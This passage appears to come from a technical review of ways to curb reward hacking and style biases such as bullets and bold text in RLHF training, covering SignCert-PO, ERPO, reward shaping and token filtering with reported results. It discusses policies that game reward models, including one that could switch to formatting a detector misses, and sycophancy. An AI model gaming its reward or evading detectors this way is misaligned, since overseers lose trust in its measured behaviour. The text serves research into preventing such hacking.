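The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features, $h$, by a list of weights and adds the results. If the overall change in the weights has size at most $\epsilon$, the advantage of answer $j$ can change by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$, where $\bar h$ is the average of the features over all answers to the prompt. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore

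$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers have an advantage of 0.3, but their features lie at distances of 3 and 10 from the average, so their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.1 and 0.03. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first advantage falls to 0.15. The second becomes −0.2, so training makes that answer less likely. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a fixed share of the advantages changes sign, 40% in one set of experiments.

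On the Pythia model, SignCert-PO had a 60.0% win rate against human-written summaries, compared with 21.0% for Dr.GRPO, using the same KL penalty and almost no extra computation. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, SignCert-PO reached 66.0%, Dr.GRPO 66.9%, and a rival method, BSPO, 78.3%. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had little preference data. Neither SignCert-PO nor Dr.GRPO prevented the collapse at $\beta = 0.001$, so SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty.

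A consistent preference for bullets could easily pass this test. Suppose the answers to a prompt differ only in whether they have bullets, which shift the features by $u$ and add $d$ to the score. If a share $p$ of the answers have bullets, each bulleted answer has an advantage of $(1-p)d$ and lies at a distance of $(1-p)\lVert u\rVert$ from the average. Each plain answer has an advantage of $-pd$ and lies at a distance of $p\lVert u\rVert$. For both kinds,

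$$\Delta_j = \frac{d}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

The method therefore keeps or discounts the preference for bullets as a whole, depending on how strongly bullets affect the score. It does not test whether readers like bullets, and a stronger bias is more likely to remain. SignCert-PO should work better against scattered errors than against a consistent preference for one style.

The experiments could not have shown much about such a preference. For the smaller models, a version of the Skywork reward model stood in for human judgement, and another version ranked the wrong answer first in more than half of RM-Bench's hard comparisons. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its win rate under the stand-in, which probably makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on a new task.

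### A penalty on the probability of prompts

The ordinary KL penalty applies to responses. A language model also gives a probability to the text of the prompt, and updates can change this even though the policy does not write the prompt. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, replace the usual penalty with one on these changes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\theta\,\|\,\rho_{\theta_0}), \qquad \rho_\theta(q) = \prod_t P_\theta(q_t\mid q_{<t})$$

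Here $\rho_\theta(q)$ is the probability that the current model assigns to prompt $q$, one token at a time, and $\rho_{\theta_0}$ is the same probability under the model before reinforcement learning. The full method, ERPO, also gives more weight to prompts to which the original model assigned higher probability.

Zhou and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.97 for prompts and 0.06 for responses with GRPO and the usual penalty, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 with ERPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, then tested it on six benchmarks at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. Average accuracy was 27.4% with GRPO and 33.6% with ERPO. The average gap between training and evaluation accuracy was also smaller with ERPO, at 3.14 points instead of 6.47, which they interpret as less reward hacking.

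Some of ERPO's gain over GRPO depends on unusual or favourable settings. GRPO did especially badly at temperatures above 1, which users seldom need for mathematics. On the MATH500 benchmark at temperatures up to 1, ERPO scored 78.7% and GRPO 68.8% when training sampled eight answers per problem, but with sixteen the scores were 77.8% and 75.2%. Halving the usual penalty weight lowered ERPO's accuracy to 59.9%, below GRPO's.

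ERPO might stop training on slang from changing the probability the model assigns to slang prompts, but the model's answers could still change. A flexible policy could add bullets to every answer without altering the probability of any prompt, so ERPO's penalty would limit bullets only through weights that affect both prompt probabilities and answers. Dropping the ordinary penalty could allow more formatting. ERPO also differs from penalising changes in the model's internal representation of a prompt, because that representation can change while the prompt's probability stays the same.

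### Lowering the reward for one style

*Reward shaping* subtracts a penalty for the unwanted feature from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the answer shows the feature and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. If $s$ is 1 for bulleted answers and 0 for others, the odds formula applies with $d - \lambda$ in place of $d$. Setting $\lambda$ equal to $d$ cancels the preference exactly.

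When the KL penalty is weak, a small change in $\lambda$ can greatly change how often the model uses bullets. With $d = 0.61$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting share of 20%, bullets rise to 43% of answers at $\lambda = 0.5$ but fall to 9% at $\lambda = 0.7$. A single penalty also applies equally to a packing list, where bullets help, and a condolence note, where they don't.

*Token filtering* leaves the tokens in an answer that are associated with the feature out of the training loss. A detector finds these tokens, which for bold text might be the asterisks around a phrase. The model can still learn from the rest of the answer.

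Bhalla and colleagues tested both methods on formatting in Dolci, the public data for Olmo 3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and tried to limit one of five features at a time: bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules or tables. A simple text search counted the features in the model's answers. For comparison, they trained another policy by the same procedure without the intervention. The results appear as

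$$\text{recovery} = \frac{f_{\text{DPO}} - f}{f_{\text{DPO}} - f_{\text{SFT}}}$$

where $f$ is the feature's rate after the modified training, $f_{\text{DPO}}$ its rate after ordinary DPO and $f_{\text{SFT}}$ its rate before DPO. If ordinary DPO raised the rate of bold text from 10% to 30% and the modified run ended at 14%, the recovery would be 80%.

Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, usually with little loss of accuracy on a broad set of ability tests. The comparison also included inoculation prompting, deleting whole examples, and activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity during training.

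Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, partly because of how the formatting was detected. Bhalla and colleagues trained each linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to detect one kind of formatting, but it often responded to formatting in general. Token filtering with such a probe therefore reduced all five kinds. Sparse autoencoders split internal activity into narrower features, so methods based on them had fewer side effects, but they also reduced the intended formatting less. For example, a feature that responds to bold text in Markdown may not respond to bold text in LaTeX.

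Token filtering works best on habits identifiable from a few tokens. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with deliberately altered data, it was less reliable than the other methods against traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, which affect the whole answer.

Heavy reward shaping can reduce general ability. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty to make a model more playful, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the weight. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy reduced it to about its level before DPO but no lower, and large weights reduced accuracy. Sycophancy was already high before DPO, and the preference data contained few clearly sycophantic answers for the method to work on.

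A recovery of 100% means the model has returned to its rate before DPO, which may not be better for readers. If DPO made tables more common because the preferred answers in its training data used them well, full recovery would undo an improvement.

Reward shaping would be easy to add to PPO, but because the policy samples its own answers, it might learn to use formatting that the detector misses. For example, a policy penalised for asterisks could start using capital letters for emphasis if the reward model also scored those highly. Testing this would require counting types of formatting that the detector does not cover.

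Developers also need to know which styles to penalise. Bhalla and colleagues compared a model's internal features on chosen and rejected answers before training. The differences predicted how the features would change after DPO with an $R^2$ of 0.9, or 0.58 for features tied to a particular kind of prompt. This comparison could show which habits training might strengthen, but like other tests on fixed answers, it may miss habits that emerge during PPO.

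### The methods compared

| Method | Algorithm | Baseline | Was style tested? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting formatted pairs | Reward-model training, then DPO | Unfiltered reward model; policy before DPO | Yes | Little bias in the reward model, but lower accuracy and more formatting after DPO |
| Counterfactual pairs | Reward-model training | Same reward models before the added training | Yes | Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but rose for lists and sycophancy |
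| SafeStyle | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning without safety data | Yes, for its effect on safety | Kept refusals; did not aim to reduce the style |
| Irrelevant details in prompts | GRPO and DPO | Models before this training | No, prompt content | More consistent reasoning, partly due to a format reward |
| Larger KL penalty | Dr.GRPO | Smaller penalties | No, general reward hacking | Collapse at $\beta = 0.001$; some hacking at 0.01 |
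| SignCert-PO | Dr.GRPO | Ordinary Dr.GRPO | No, general reward hacking | Win rate rose from 21.0% to 60.0% on one model, with no gain on another |
| ERPO | GRPO | GRPO with the usual KL penalty | No, mathematics | Average accuracy rose from 27.4% to 33.6% |
| Token filtering and reward shaping | DPO | Ordinary DPO | Yes | Reduced the target formatting and often other formatting, usually with little loss of ability |
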